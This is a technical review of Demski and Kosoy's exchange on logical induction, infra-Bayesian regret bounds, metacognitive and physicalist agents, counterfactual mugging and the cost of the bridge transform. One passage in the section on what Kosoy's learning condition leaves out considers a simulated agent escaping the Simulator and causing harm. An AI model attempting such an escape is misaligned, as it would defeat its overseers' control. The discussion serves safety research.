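Demski thinks logical induction gives a more general picture of rational belief change. Anyone who proposes a constraint on beliefs has to describe a trader that would exploit a reasoner who violated it. The theory doesn't otherwise restrict how the reasoner works internally. Demski suspects that an infra-Bayesian agent would need unrealistic assumptions to conclude that its own update rule is better than the alternatives, but could not say which. One reason to want more freedom in how an agent updates is that some computation may produce better-informed beliefs than the agent's own.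 The agent might then do best to adopt them, even if it can't reconstruct the evidence behind them.

Kosoy replied that a metacognitive agent already covers this case, because it can run the computation and treat the output as evidence about the world. Demski asked whether a metacognitive agent could imitate every reasoner of the wider kind by simulating it and adopting its conclusions. Kosoy was fairly sure it could.

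Demski pointed out that simulating a reasoner might take much more computing time than being one. Kosoy agreed that an agent would learn slowly and compute inefficiently if all its hypotheses treated programs as black boxes. She suggested hypotheses that use some programs as black boxes but also have explicit structure. This leaves a narrower disagreement about how much computing time simulating a reasoner takes.

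Kosoy also objected to exploitability as a standard. She asked why an agent should care about losing to traders if its environment contains no such trades, as when a robot has to decide whether to cross a frozen lake. She thinks that standards for belief should follow from standards for action. Demski accepted that this was a weakness but thought the standard was useful because it implies many properties that people want for other reasons. Demski also wanted a formal connection between the standard and practical success.

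In a related discussion, Demski complained that a theory without logical reasoning explains less about how a capable agent decides. Demski did not claim that an agent is defective if its beliefs fail to respect logic, for example if it assigns a probability below 1 to a statement with a short proof, and knew of no decision problem in which such an agent must do badly.

### A button that an agent can always press tomorrow

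Demski's best example for logical induction is the procrastination paradox. An agent wants only to press a button on some day, no matter which. It can always wait until tomorrow, but if it waits every day, it fails. A regret bound over T days fits this goal badly, because an agent that hasn't pressed the button by day T may still press it on day T + 1.

Demski argues that an agent using a logical inductor's conditional estimates would eventually press the button. Suppose it never does. The statement "the agent never presses the button" is then true, so sound axioms can't refute it, and the inductor's probability for it converges to a value above zero, say 5 percent. The agent's estimated chance of success if it waits should therefore stay near or below 95 percent, while pressing the button today guarantees success. The agent should eventually prefer to press it, which contradicts the assumption.

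This argument has a gap because the theorem about related statements limits the difference between two prices, but the estimate for pressing the button today is their ratio. Both prices approach zero if the agent never presses the button. Suppose the price of "the agent presses the button today" is 0.001, and the price of "the agent presses the button today and succeeds" is 0.0005. The two prices are almost equal, as they should be, but the estimated chance of success is only 50 percent.

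Kosoy said she would be interested in a rigorous theorem about problems of this kind. She leaned toward ruling out goals that refer to an unlimited future. A theory that had all the good properties of infra-Bayesianism and allowed a wider range of goals would convince her otherwise, but she didn't think logical induction was such a theory. Demski agreed, and suspected that a broader theory contains both infra-Bayesianism and logical induction.

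Part of this disagreement is about human values. Demski thinks of them as the endpoint of a long process of deliberation, which a computer might approach but never calculate exactly. Kosoy can equally imagine that people's values are more or less fixed and that philosophical deliberation is a show they put on for strategic reasons. She gives more weight to arguments about rational agents in general.

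### Regret bounds for infra-Bayesian agents

Most of the regret bounds proved for infra-Bayesian agents concern bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses an option, called an arm, and observes an outcome. In the version studied by Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, each hypothesis assigns a set of distributions to each arm. After the agent chooses an arm, Murphy picks a distribution from the true hypothesis's set, and his choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. Let v(x) be the lowest expected reward that the true hypothesis allows for arm x, and let V be the highest value of v(x) over all arms. The regret over T rounds is

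T·V − (the agent's expected total reward).

For example, suppose an algorithm sets a city's traffic lights each day. The expected number of leisure trips is stable, but drivers divide them unpredictably between the beach and the cinema. The algorithm can learn the expected total without learning to predict the division. It then has to do about as well as the best fixed settings would do under the worst division.

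Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and acts on the most optimistic one. It pulls the same arm until the average outcome lets it discard enough of the set. Up to logarithmic factors, its regret grows no faster than √T. The regret grows only roughly as log T if there is always a clear gap between the average outcomes allowed by the true hypothesis and those allowed by a misleadingly optimistic one.

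The proof relies on four assumptions:

- Each hypothesis restricts only the average outcome.
- The restrictions are equations, not inequalities.
- The reward is a convex function of the outcome, and a small change in the outcome changes it only slightly.
- A limited number of parameters describe the hypotheses, the equations are linear in those parameters, and every hypothesis imposes the same number of independent equations.

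These conditions exclude some simple beliefs about programs. "P outputs yes with probability between 0.3 and 0.7" is excluded because it is a pair of inequalities. Kosoy reports that simple bandits with inequalities on the expected reward often have poor regret bounds. "P and Q agree" is an equation, because it sets the probability of disagreement to zero, but it can't belong to the same class of hypotheses as total ignorance, which imposes no equations.

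The constants are also large, so even a known rate can be of little practical help. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, two parameters and one equation, rewards range from −1 to 1, and the other quantities in the bound have the favourable value of 1. Kosoy's bound then exceeds the maximum possible regret for the first 30 million rounds, so it gives no useful limit in that period, though the true regret may be much lower.

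Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove a more general bound:

regret ≤ 2T·d(ε) + α + 2Tδ, where ε = √(β/T).

Here β limits the total error of the agent's forecasts, α limits the total amount by which they overstate its rewards, and δ is the probability that either limit fails. The coefficient d(ε) measures how much reward the agent may have to give up because some hypotheses are hard to distinguish from its forecasts. If d(ε) shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and α and β grow slowly enough, then regret grows no faster than T raised to some power less than 1. If d(ε) shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve this.

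Appel and Kosoy produce the forecasts with a prediction market, an idea they partly credit to logical induction. Each hypothesis has a bettor, and the market sets forecasts that keep the bettors' total wealth constant whatever happens. The bettor for a true hypothesis reliably gains when the forecast is far from everything that hypothesis allows. That bettor's wealth can't exceed the market's total, so the total error is limited. With 1,000 hypotheses, the squared errors add up to at most 12.2 with 99 percent probability, on a scale where the largest possible error in one round is 1. This limit doesn't grow with the number of rounds. Another bettor profits if the forecasts keep overstating the agent's rewards. In this proof, the forecasts' resistance to exploitation leads directly to a guarantee about the agent's actions, at a known rate.

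For the bandits in Kosoy's earlier work, the new bound still grows as √T but is proportional to the number of parameters instead of its square. Appel and Kosoy also cover reinforcement learning in separate episodes. With H steps per episode, S states, A actions and T episodes, regret grows as H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). The new result requires finitely many states and actions and a restriction on the expected reward per episode. Each episode starts afresh, so a mistake can't do permanent damage.

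Neither work provides a fast algorithm. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives one that runs in polynomial time when the arms and the outcomes each form a ball, the rewards are linear, and the hypotheses impose suitable equations. Kosoy and Pathak first proved a bound that grows as T^(2/3), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then improved it to √T, which is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. The problem becomes NP-hard if the outcomes form a simplex, which is the set of all probability distributions over a finite list, such as the possible outputs of a program.

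### Applying the bounds to programs

None of these three works gives the agent a computer or treats program outputs as unknown mathematical facts, but their theorems can still apply to simple cases. Suppose an agent bets each round on whether P outputs yes, losing $100 if it is wrong, and can pay $1 to run P first. If its only hypothesis is total ignorance, Murphy may change the output between rounds. The best policy under that hypothesis is to run P every time, so an agent that pays $1 forever has no regret, even though P's output never changes and running it once would have been enough.

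The bound becomes useful if "P outputs yes" and "P outputs no" are separate hypotheses. The best policy for the true hypothesis loses nothing, so an agent with low regret has to learn the output. Each additional program with two possible outputs doubles the number of hypotheses. For 100 such programs, Appel and Kosoy's limit on the total squared error is only about 75 and holds with 99 percent probability, but their market would need about 10^30 bettors, one for each possible table of outputs.

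The bounds also count rounds without separating mathematical samples from physical ones. If an agent runs a thousand programs between two observations of the world, the bounds don't account for those runs unless the definition of a round includes them. These theorems therefore don't imply the result Kosoy wants for metacognitive agents, which is that difficult mathematics doesn't increase the number of physical samples needed.

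### Comparing the guarantees

| Approach | Object of belief | Guarantee | Rate | Computability | Choice of what to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | Every statement in a formal language | No efficient trader can exploit the prices | None | Computable, with unknown running time | Follows a given sequence of theorems |
| Bounded inductive rationality | Rewards of available options | Estimates are not too high on average, and hypotheses the agent keeps rejecting have failed tests | Known for overestimation only | Slightly slower than the hypotheses | Agent chooses which hypotheses to test |
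| Optimal estimators | Answers to a family of questions | No fast program has a noticeably lower average error | Excess error shrinks as questions get longer | Polynomial time, but may not exist | None |
| Robust bandits | Outcomes of actions | Reward close to the true hypothesis's worst case | √T | Polynomial time in a special case | Agent chooses actions, not programs |
| Robust online decision-making | Outcomes of actions or episodes | Same as for robust bandits | √T in the two main examples | No fast algorithm given | Agent chooses actions, not programs |
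| Metacognitive agents | Programs and the outside world | Proposed regret bound with separate sample counts | None proved | Depends on the hypotheses | Agent chooses which programs to run |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | Programs and physics | Agrees with conventional agents in simple cases | None proved | Finite, but the number of universes grows exponentially | Agent chooses which programs to run |

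Specific theorems could settle much of the dispute. Kosoy's first criticism would be answered by a regret bound for an agent that acts on a logical inductor's conditional estimates. A counterexample in which such an agent's regret grows in proportion to T would support her. Resolving the button problem requires a theorem showing that the estimate for an action stays accurate even as the inductor's probability that the agent will take that action approaches zero.

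For a guarantee about rates, logical induction needs a bound on total pricing errors for some restricted class of statements, such as those about programs with a known time limit. Kosoy's approach needs a proof that a metacognitive agent can learn with separate bounds on the number of mathematical and physical samples. Both would also need a proof that an algorithm can achieve these bounds in polynomial time.

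A theorem answering the fourth criticism should compare two agents with the same hypotheses, only one of which can change how it learns. It would have to show that the agent that can change needs fewer samples or less computing time, including the time it spends finding a better way to learn. Answering Demski's question about imitation would instead require showing that a metacognitive agent can match any efficient reasoner that no efficient trader can exploit, with only a polynomial increase in computing time and samples. If imitating some such reasoner takes far more computing time or samples than that, Demski would have a practical reason to prefer the wider class of updates.

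## Can a physicalist agent learn mathematics with limited computing time?

Kosoy has proposed a regret condition that defines what it would mean for a physicalist agent to learn about programs by running them. The theory had lacked such a definition for years. In a note added to *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* a year after its publication, Kosoy wrote that she had made little progress on its open problems because she had mostly been working on regret bounds for bandits.

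The definition probably dates from between August 2024 and December 2025. Kosoy presents it as a possible answer to a conflict that Demski described in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (August 2024). She also mentioned the condition in a comment on that essay, and a list of links in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* dates the comment to December 12, 2025. By then she was calling the theory Formal Computational Realism, but the definition still uses the old name.

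### Why the agent learns mathematics and not physics

A class of hypotheses is learnable if some family of policies has regret that approaches zero in every environment in the class. Permanent mistakes can make this impossible. In an example from *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, the agent's first move sends it to Heaven or Hell forever, and the agent doesn't know which move leads where. If the loss per turn is 0 in Heaven and 1 in Hell, every agent has an expected loss of at least 1/2 per turn in one of the two possible environments.

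Kosoy's agent therefore keeps a fixed prior about physics, as it does with a quoted prior, and learns what programs output. It doesn't have to learn which physical hypothesis is true.

The agent can still respond to what it observes, because its plan can specify different actions for different observations. But if its prior gives almost no weight to the true physics, more computing time won't correct the mistake.

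### The Simulator, the Learner and the Controller

Kosoy divides the agent into three modules. The Simulator is a computer that runs programs. The Learner chooses which programs to start or stop, reads the results, and writes a program for the Controller. The Controller is a second computer that receives observations from the outside world and chooses actions.

The agent's history has two phases. In training, the Learner works with the Simulator and has no contact with the outside world. In deployment, the Controller runs the program the Learner wrote.

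Suppose the agent again has to get a robot across a frozen lake, this time with a single program, W, that simulates the ice. W's input is a number from 1 to 10,000, which sets details such as the recent weather, and its output is either "holds" or "breaks". The physical prior treats all 10,000 inputs as equally likely to describe the real lake. Losing the robot is a loss of 1, and using the fuel to drive around the lake is a loss of 0.3. Driving across is better if W outputs "breaks" on fewer than 3,000 inputs.

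During training, the Learner has the Simulator run W on some of the inputs. The Learner might then write a program that drives the robot straight across, or one that turns back if the ice creaks. The robot moves only in deployment, so a bad guess during training wastes only computing time.

Kosoy assumes that the Simulator can run any program, and that any program that halts will finish quickly compared with a long enough training phase. She does not spell out the technical assumptions this requires.

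### How the agent gets its own source code

To choose a policy, the agent has to suppose that the Learner's code behaves in one way or another, so it needs the text of that code. A program can't simply contain a complete copy of itself, because the copy would need to contain another copy, and so on.

Quining solves this by storing part of the text once and using it twice. The following instruction is an example in English:

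Print the following text, then print it again in quotation marks: "Print the following text, then print it again in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction prints exactly the same line, including the quoted part. A program can construct its own text the same way and then analyse it instead of printing it.

Many different programs can follow the same theory and have access to their own source code in this way. Kosoy notes that the theory's recommendations may therefore depend on which program is following it. She thinks this could help with some decision problems in which agents that keep to their original prior do worse than agents that consider only the physical effects of their actions. For example, a problem might penalise one program while another that follows the same theory does well. She does not explain how a designer should choose between such programs.

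People don't know their own source code, but Kosoy doesn't consider this a serious obstacle. A person can take advice from the theory by following a procedure that has access to its own text, without knowing how their brain works. Using the theory to describe another agent's goals requires that agent's code, but the agent itself doesn't need to know it.

### The parts of the learning condition

The first part is a class H of hypotheses about programs. Each hypothesis Θ is a belief about Γ, the set of computational universes. In the lake example, H could contain two hypotheses:

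- Safe: W outputs "breaks" on at most 1,000 of the 10,000 inputs.
- Dangerous: W outputs "breaks" on at least 5,000 of them.

Both leave Murphy free to choose which inputs these are.

The second part is the fixed prior about physics, ξ (xi). For each computational universe γ, ξ(γ) is a belief about the physical world. If W outputs "breaks" on 1,000 inputs in γ, then ξ(γ) gives the ice a 10 percent chance of breaking. Kosoy describes a physical world only by α, the set of computational universes compatible with that world. The agent's loss depends on α.

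The prior and the hypotheses must be compatible. First, a physical world paired with γ must be consistent with γ. Second, if that world is also consistent with another universe γ′, then ξ(γ′) must allow it at least as much weight as ξ(γ) does. A similar rule applies to the beliefs in H, so that the combined belief meets the coherence condition from Ogren's revision of the theory. Designers can start with any prior that meets the first requirement, because it has a unique smallest extension that meets the second.

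The third part is computational time, τ (tau), which measures the length of the training phase. A policy gives the probabilities of the Learner's next command and the next symbol of its program after every possible exchange with the Simulator. A metapolicy μ (mu) contains one policy for each training length. The condition compares agents with different training lengths, so the policy for τ = 500 starts training from the beginning.

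Next, Kosoy defines what it means to suppose that the Learner follows a policy π at training length τ. The agent considers only the computational universes that meet two requirements:

- For every training length shorter than τ, the Learner's code does exactly what μ prescribes.
- For every training length up to and including τ, the whole agent acts in the outside world as it would if the Learner followed μ at the shorter lengths and π at τ.

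These are the consistent counterpossibles. As in the original theory, every other universe counts as having no loss. Let V_τ(π) be the worst expected loss that remains, given Θ and ξ.

The condition also allows for random choices. Suppose the Learner has a 1 percent chance of writing a bad program, and the world contains 1,000 copies of the agent that make their random choices independently. If the loss is 1 whenever any copy writes a bad program, the expected loss is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 0.9999. Kosoy wants such a Learner to count as nearly right, so the condition allows a similar policy to replace the Learner's, as long as the distance d between the two is added to the loss. This distance is the total variation distance between the exchanges that the two policies produce, maximized over the Simulator's responses. Here, a policy that never writes the bad program has no loss and is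 0.01 away, so the resulting loss is at most 0.01.

The allowance is large because at least one copy in this world almost certainly fails. If longer training reduces each copy's chance of failure to one in a million, the chance that any of the 1,000 copies fails is only about 0.1 percent. But the condition doesn't limit the number of copies, so for any failure rate, a world could have enough copies to make a failure likely.

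The last part, the regret term ε(Θ, N), limits the average regret over the first N training lengths and must approach zero as N grows. Kosoy multiplies it by e_τ, the highest probability the agent's beliefs allow for a world containing a copy of the agent that has followed μ at every training length shorter than τ. Suppose this probability is 0.01 and ε is 0.05. Without the factor e_τ, the agent could do as badly as possible whenever it exists, because this would add at most 0.01 to its expected loss, which is less than the 0.05 allowed. Multiplying by e_τ lowers the limit to 0.0005, so the agent has to do well in the worlds that contain it.

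### The whole condition

A metapolicy μ learns a hypothesis Θ if

Σ min_π [V_τ(π) + d(π, μ_τ)] ≤ Σ (min_π V_τ(π) + e_τ·ε(Θ, N)),

where both sums run over the training lengths τ = 0, 1, …, N − 1, and μ_τ is the policy that μ prescribes for length τ. The left side is the agent's total loss, with the allowance for randomness. The right side is the total loss of the best policy for Θ, plus the permitted regret. In words, an agent that doesn't know which hypothesis in H is true must, on average over many training lengths, do almost as well as one that does.

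The best policy for Θ may also depend on the Simulator's answers, so knowing Θ doesn't mean knowing every output. An agent that knew the Dangerous hypothesis was true would know that at least half of the inputs lead to "breaks", but not which ones.

In the lake example, the regret for one training length can't exceed 0.7, the difference between losing the robot and driving around. If the Learner needs 100 steps to choose reliably and makes only negligible errors after that, its total regret is at most about 70.

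| Training lengths considered (N) | Average regret at most about |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 |
| 100,000 | 0.0007 |

### Why the Learner has to sample at random

Suppose the Learner wants to know whether a faster program always gives the same output as W. Murphy can change the faster program's output on 1 percent of the 10,000 inputs, which is 100 inputs. If the Learner always checks the same 100 inputs, Murphy changes others, and the Learner finds no difference. If it draws 100 inputs at random, with repeats allowed, the chance that it finds at least one change is

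1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63.

| Inputs checked | Chance of finding a change, inputs fixed in advance | Chance of finding a change, random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 63% |
| 300 | 0 | 95% |
| 500 | 0 | 99.3% |
| 1,000 | 0 | More than 99.99% |

With inputs fixed in advance, the Learner would need to check 9,901 of them to be sure of finding a change.

Murphy can also make the sample unrepresentative. Under the Dangerous hypothesis, he can choose a computational universe in which W outputs "holds" on inputs 1 to 100 and "breaks" on all the others. A Learner that checks only the first 100 inputs sees no failures and sends the robot across, for an expected loss of 0.99, compared with 0.3 for driving around. The Learner could eventually check every input if there were only 10,000, but a realistic simulation might have more possible inputs than any computer could run.

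A Learner can sample 100 inputs at random and send the robot across if fewer than 30 of the runs output "breaks". If half or more of all inputs lead to "breaks", the chance of wrongly crossing is less than 1 in 10,000. Under the Safe hypothesis, the chance of wrongly driving around is even smaller. Murphy gains nothing by choosing which inputs lead to "breaks", because every input is equally likely to be sampled.

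This works because a computational universe specifies the Learner's probabilities but not the results of its random draws. A pseudorandom number generator would not be enough, since its outputs are part of the universe that Murphy chooses. Kosoy also requires the Learner's probabilities to be rational numbers, so that a program can calculate them exactly. She notes that it might be more realistic to allow only probabilities that a finite number of fair coin tosses can produce.

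### What the condition leaves out

In the condition, a policy's V_τ at training length τ depends only on how the agent would act in the outside world, so two policies that lead to the same external behaviour have the same V_τ, whatever programs they run during training. The condition ignores the side effects of running programs. Kosoy's reason is that the agent can't experiment freely if any experiment might do lasting harm.

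One such side effect is that the agent might care about the simulations themselves. If the Learner simulates a painful plan a thousand times, and the simulated people really suffer, the condition gives it no reason to run fewer simulations, so an agent could meet the condition perfectly and still cause a great deal of suffering in training.

Another danger is that a simulated agent might escape from the computer. Kosoy argues that this is unlikely during training, because nothing inside the Simulator receives observations from the outside world that would help it learn how to attack that world. But the Learner runs simulations based on the physical prior, so a program inside one could still learn what kinds of hardware are likely to exist. In deployment, the danger would come from the particular algorithm the Controller runs, which the condition does take into account. Kosoy adds that designers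 could let the agent modify itself to become safer, though this would probably require a carefully chosen prior.

The condition also relies on the Simulator, much as the original theory relies on the agent's computer. Kosoy applies the policy only to copies of the Learner that are connected to the real Simulator, so the guarantee doesn't apply to a copy with a faulty Simulator. She treats the Controller the same way, because the agent's actions and observations would otherwise lose their meaning.

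Kosoy's agent is also short-sighted about computational time. Suppose a predictor looks at what the agent would do after 100 steps of training, and one possible choice there adds 0.5 to the loss at every longer training length. At those longer lengths, the condition holds the earlier choice fixed, so the extra loss appears on both sides of the inequality and doesn't count as regret. If it did count, a single choice at one training length could do permanent damage at all later ones, and the agent would face the Heaven and Hell problem again. The short-sightedness matters only if agents with different training lengths affect each other, so it does no harm in a world with a single agent and no such predictor.

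Kosoy accepts that ignoring side effects and allowing for randomness both depart from the rule that an agent should choose the best plan under its prior. She defends them with a principle from Yudkowsky's early work on decision theory that a fair problem depends only on what an agent decides, not on how it decides.

The allowance for randomness can hide a large loss when a small change in the agent's probabilities causes a large change in a predictor's behaviour. Suppose Omega pays $1,000 × p, where p is the probability that the agent chooses a certain option. If p is 0.99 instead of 1, the agent loses only $10. But if Omega pays $1,000 only when p is exactly 1, an agent with p = 0.99 gets nothing. Its loss as a fraction of the payment is 1, but under the condition it is only 0.01, because the agent's policy is within 0.01 of one with p = 1. Kosoy suspects, but has not proved, that when a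 small change in the agent's probabilities causes only a small change in Omega's behaviour, the agent will eventually choose as functional decision theory recommends.

### Programs that never halt

Suppose a program T searches for a counterexample to a conjecture and halts only if it finds one. Even if the Simulator has run T for a billion steps without it halting, T might still halt at the next step. The agent can test the hypothesis that T halts within a million steps and outputs "yes", but however long it waits, it can't refute the hypothesis that T outputs "yes" at some unspecified time.

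Kosoy's condition requires nothing of the agent for such programs. She expects the regret term to depend on how complex a hypothesis is and on how long, according to that hypothesis, the computations needed to test it would take. If T never halts, any hypothesis that gives a time limit for T is false. Under a hypothesis that gives no limit, the test could take forever, so the requirement never takes effect.

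This excludes some facts that are easy to prove. For example, the condition doesn't require the agent to know that a program consisting of one endless loop never halts. The agent can learn that a proof checker accepts a proof of this, because the checker halts, but the condition still doesn't require it to conclude anything about the loop.

The loss may be small in practice. A prediction about a physical computer concerns some finite number of steps, and "run T for a billion steps and report whether it has stopped" is a program that always halts, so the condition covers hypotheses about it. Logical inductors have a similar limitation, since they learn more reliably that a program won't halt within a given time than that it will never halt.

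### Paying Omega for a digit of π

In a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a plan to pay is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

After the coin has landed tails, paying costs the agent $100 and gains it nothing. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) chooses the plan that looks best under its original prior and keeps to it, so it pays. In the logical version, Omega uses a binary digit of π instead of a coin. If the digit is unfavourable, the agent pays because of a possibility that was mathematically false all along.

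Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a case in which Omega comes back every week forever and always uses the same toss or the same digit. UDT recommends paying every time, so after 100 weeks the agent has lost $10,000, and it will never stop paying.

Demski's second example is Lizard World, where lizards reward agents whose policy is to refuse Omega. Suppose the agent's prior gives Lizard World and Earth equal probability, and the reward is worth $20,000. A policy of refusing is then worth $10,000 in expectation. A policy of paying is worth $2,475, because it gains $4,950 with probability one half. The agent therefore refuses Omega even after seeing overwhelming evidence that it is on Earth. Agents need broad priors to learn, and a broad prior probably contains many such worlds.

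A commenter on the essay replied that ordinary Bayesian agents have the same problem. For example, such an agent might avoid apples all its life because it expects a god to reward it for this after death. Demski agreed that this was a problem too, but thought it was significantly worse for UDT. An agent that updates can at least disregard Lizard World once it sees that it is on Earth.

Under Demski's proposed requirement, Eventual Learning, an agent must eventually update on every fact it observes, but it may wait a long time first. An agent that waits 100 weeks would pay Omega $10,000 in total if the coin landed tails and receive $1 million if it landed heads. Before the toss, that plan is worth $495,000, ignoring any discount for later payments. The agent gets part of the benefit of keeping to its prior, and its losses eventually stop. Another commenter objected that the trade-off remains,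 because the agent must still choose whether to update at each decision. Demski saw no conflict between the two views, since an agent that faces many decisions can update for some of them and not for others.

In her comment on the essay, Kosoy agreed that no agent can both keep perfectly to its prior and learn. She would have the agent keep to its prior about physics and learn about logic. The agent would therefore keep paying Omega over an ordinary coin toss, even if Omega used the same toss every time.

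Her answer for digits of π depends on whether Omega reuses the digit. She considers a mugging that repeats at successive training lengths, so the agent has had more time to compute by each new round.

| Digit that Omega uses | Average gain from always paying | Average gain from always refusing |
|---|---|---|
| The same unfavourable digit every round | −$100 | 0 |
| A new digit every round, half of them favourable | $4,950 | 0 |
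| A new digit every ten rounds, half of them favourable | $4,950 | 0 |

If Omega reuses one unfavourable digit, the best policy under the true hypothesis is to refuse to pay. An agent that always pays has a constant regret of $100 per round, so it fails the condition. If the digits are new and the agent has found no pattern in them, its best available hypothesis is that half are favourable, under which the best policy is to pay.

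"New" is difficult to define. A short program can calculate every digit of π, so an agent with enough time could learn each digit before Omega asks about it. Whether a digit counts as new must then depend on what the agent could have worked out by then. Kosoy leaves the exact criterion for further research.

Her answer also doesn't solve the Lizard World problem. Whether the agent lives among lizards is a question about physics, so the agent keeps to its prior. If ξ gives Lizard World a probability of one half, the agent will still refuse Omega on Earth. The designers would have to choose a prior that gives such worlds little weight.

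Demski gives a reason to doubt that designers can choose so well. Suppose they have narrowed the right prior for an AI system down to two candidates, and using the wrong one, or even an equal mixture of the two, would be catastrophic. The designers would want the system to find out which candidate is right, if it can, and then use that one. Kosoy's condition takes ξ as given, so the agent can learn which prior is right only if that is a question about what programs output.

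### A definition without an algorithm

Kosoy's condition specifies what an agent should achieve, but she did not give an algorithm that meets it or prove that one exists. In her December 2025 comment, she wrote that she believed the condition implied something like Demski's Eventual Learning, but that she had left a formal proof for future work.

The definition leaves open several things that a proof would need, including a formula for ε and an exact statement of what the Simulator can do. Without the formula, nobody can say how much training an agent needs. Kosoy also assumes that every belief splits into a part about programs and a part about physics given those programs, and she doesn't know whether to relax this assumption.

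The 2021 theory allows only finitely many programs, but a condition about ever longer training is most useful when the number of programs is unlimited. At a workshop in January 2023, Kosoy wrote down a way to extend the bridge transform to infinite lists of programs. The transform tests a hypothesis by replacing one table of program outputs with another. Her extension would allow a replacement only if each new output depends on finitely many old ones and each old output affects finitely many new ones.

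The condition doesn't directly limit the Learner's own computing time either. It counts only training steps, so the Learner could take a million years to choose each command and still meet it. Random sampling and a simple rule are enough for two hypotheses about one program, but a realistic class would contain far more hypotheses than a Learner could test one by one, so the Learner would need a faster way to search them.

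## Which beliefs about programs are cheap enough to compute with?

If n programs each output yes or no, the set Γ of computational universes has 2^n elements. The bridge transform works with subsets of Γ, of which there are 2^(2^n). Its definition also involves every function from Γ to itself.

| | 3 programs | 10 programs |
|---|---|---|
| Computational universes | 8 | 1,024 |
| Sets of computational universes | 256 | About 1.8 × 10^308 |
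| Replacement functions | 16,777,216 | More than 10^3,082 |

The last row is less of a problem than it looks, because a computer can find the most damaging replacement for one loss function by choosing a replacement for each universe separately. With ten programs, that means comparing about a million pairs of universes. The number of sets is the harder problem.

Some of these sets have short descriptions. If the physical world settles what certain programs output and leaves the others open, a list that marks each program "yes", "no" or "open" describes the set completely. There are 27 such lists for three programs and 59,049 for ten. These lists can't describe every set, because a world might settle that programs P and Q agree without settling what either outputs.

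Kosoy and Appel found one case in which short lists are enough. Suppose the only programs are a conventional agent's own decisions, and the agent is totally ignorant of its policy. For any complete sequence of actions and observations, the largest set the transform allows contains every policy that could have produced that sequence. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between two actions after each of 21 possible histories. One complete sequence fixes the choice after three of those histories and leaves the other 18 choices open. The set therefore contains 2^18, or 262,144, policies, but a list of the three fixed choices describes it.

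The transform's computational complexity in general is unknown. In 2021 Kosoy and Appel suggested that a theory of agents with bounded simplicity priors might require analyzing this complexity. Nobody appears to have published a fast general algorithm for the transform or a proof that none exists.

### Infinitely many programs

A realistic agent can't fix a finite list of programs in advance. Kosoy's 2023 extension of the transform to infinite lists allows a replacement only if each old output affects finitely many new outputs. For example, it allows swapping the outputs of each neighbouring pair of programs, but not copying the first program's output to all the others.

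Infinite sets of physical states cause a different difficulty, because a tiny change in a hypothesis can completely change the answer to whether the world runs program P. Suppose a dial shows exactly 0.5 if P outputs 0, and 0.5 + 1/k if P outputs 1. For every whole number k, the reading reveals P's output, so the agent is certain that the world runs P. As k grows, the two readings converge, and in the limit they are the same and the world need not run P. Kosoy and Appel proved that this jump cannot happen when all the sets are finite. For infinite sets, they reported only that a weaker property, Scott continuity, still seems to hold. An agent that approximates an infinite hypothesis with finite ones therefore can't assume that the answers will be close.

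### What a frugal universal prior must do

Even without the bridge transform, an agent needs a prior it can afford to use. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy calls the goal a frugal universal prior and sets four requirements:

- It gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions.
- It includes hypotheses detailed enough for the real world.
- For each hypothesis, the agent can find a nearly optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of its history and of the hypothesis's description.
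- If no mistake is permanent, the agent can also learn which hypothesis is true in polynomial time, with a good regret bound.

She also asks for versions that use sets of distributions, versions for metacognitive agents, and versions for physicalist ones.

Existing priors meet some of these requirements. AIXI's prior gives more weight to short programs and is rich enough, but it is uncomputable. Limiting the programs' running time makes the prior computable, but computing it usually still takes far too long. Agents can learn efficiently if each hypothesis is a table with few states, but such tables can't describe much. Twenty objects with ten possible conditions each have 10^20 combined states.

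Kosoy therefore wants a language for building large hypotheses out of small parts that keep the computation manageable. She thinks it plausible that deep learning already uses something like a frugal universal prior. She gives that research lower priority, partly because many academics already work on it and partly because a breakthrough could make AI systems much more capable.

### Learning an automaton from two kinds of query

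A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads an input one symbol at a time, changing state as it goes. Its output depends on the state in which it finishes. Suppose a slow program D reads a string of 0s and 1s and outputs yes if the number of 1s is a multiple of 3. There are 2,047 strings of at most ten digits, counting the empty one, so D's outputs on them give Γ 2^2,047 elements. An automaton with three states predicts every one of these outputs:

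| State | Output | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | Yes | A | B |
| B | No | B | C |
| C | No | C | A |

An agent that doesn't know the rule can find this automaton with two kinds of query. It can run D on a string of its choice, and it can propose an automaton and receive a counterexample if the proposal is wrong.

The agent starts by running D on the empty string, 0, 1, 10 and 11. D outputs yes on the first two and no on the other three, so the agent proposes a two-state automaton that outputs yes until it reads a 1 and no forever after. The counterexample is 111, for which D outputs yes. The agent now knows that 1 and 11 lead to different states, because adding a 1 gives no in the first case and yes in the second. It adds a third state and runs D on 01, 101, 110, 1101 and 1111 to work out the remaining transitions. After eleven different inputs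 and one wrong proposal, it has the correct automaton.

The number of queries these algorithms need is polynomial in the size of the smallest correct automaton. No computer supplies counterexamples on request, but Kosoy describes two substitutes. The agent can test its proposal on randomly drawn inputs, which is enough if it only needs to be right about most inputs drawn that way. Or it can use its current automaton to answer questions as they come up and treat each mistake as a counterexample. Each counterexample reveals at least one new state, so an agent facing a 50-state automaton makes at most 49 mistakes.

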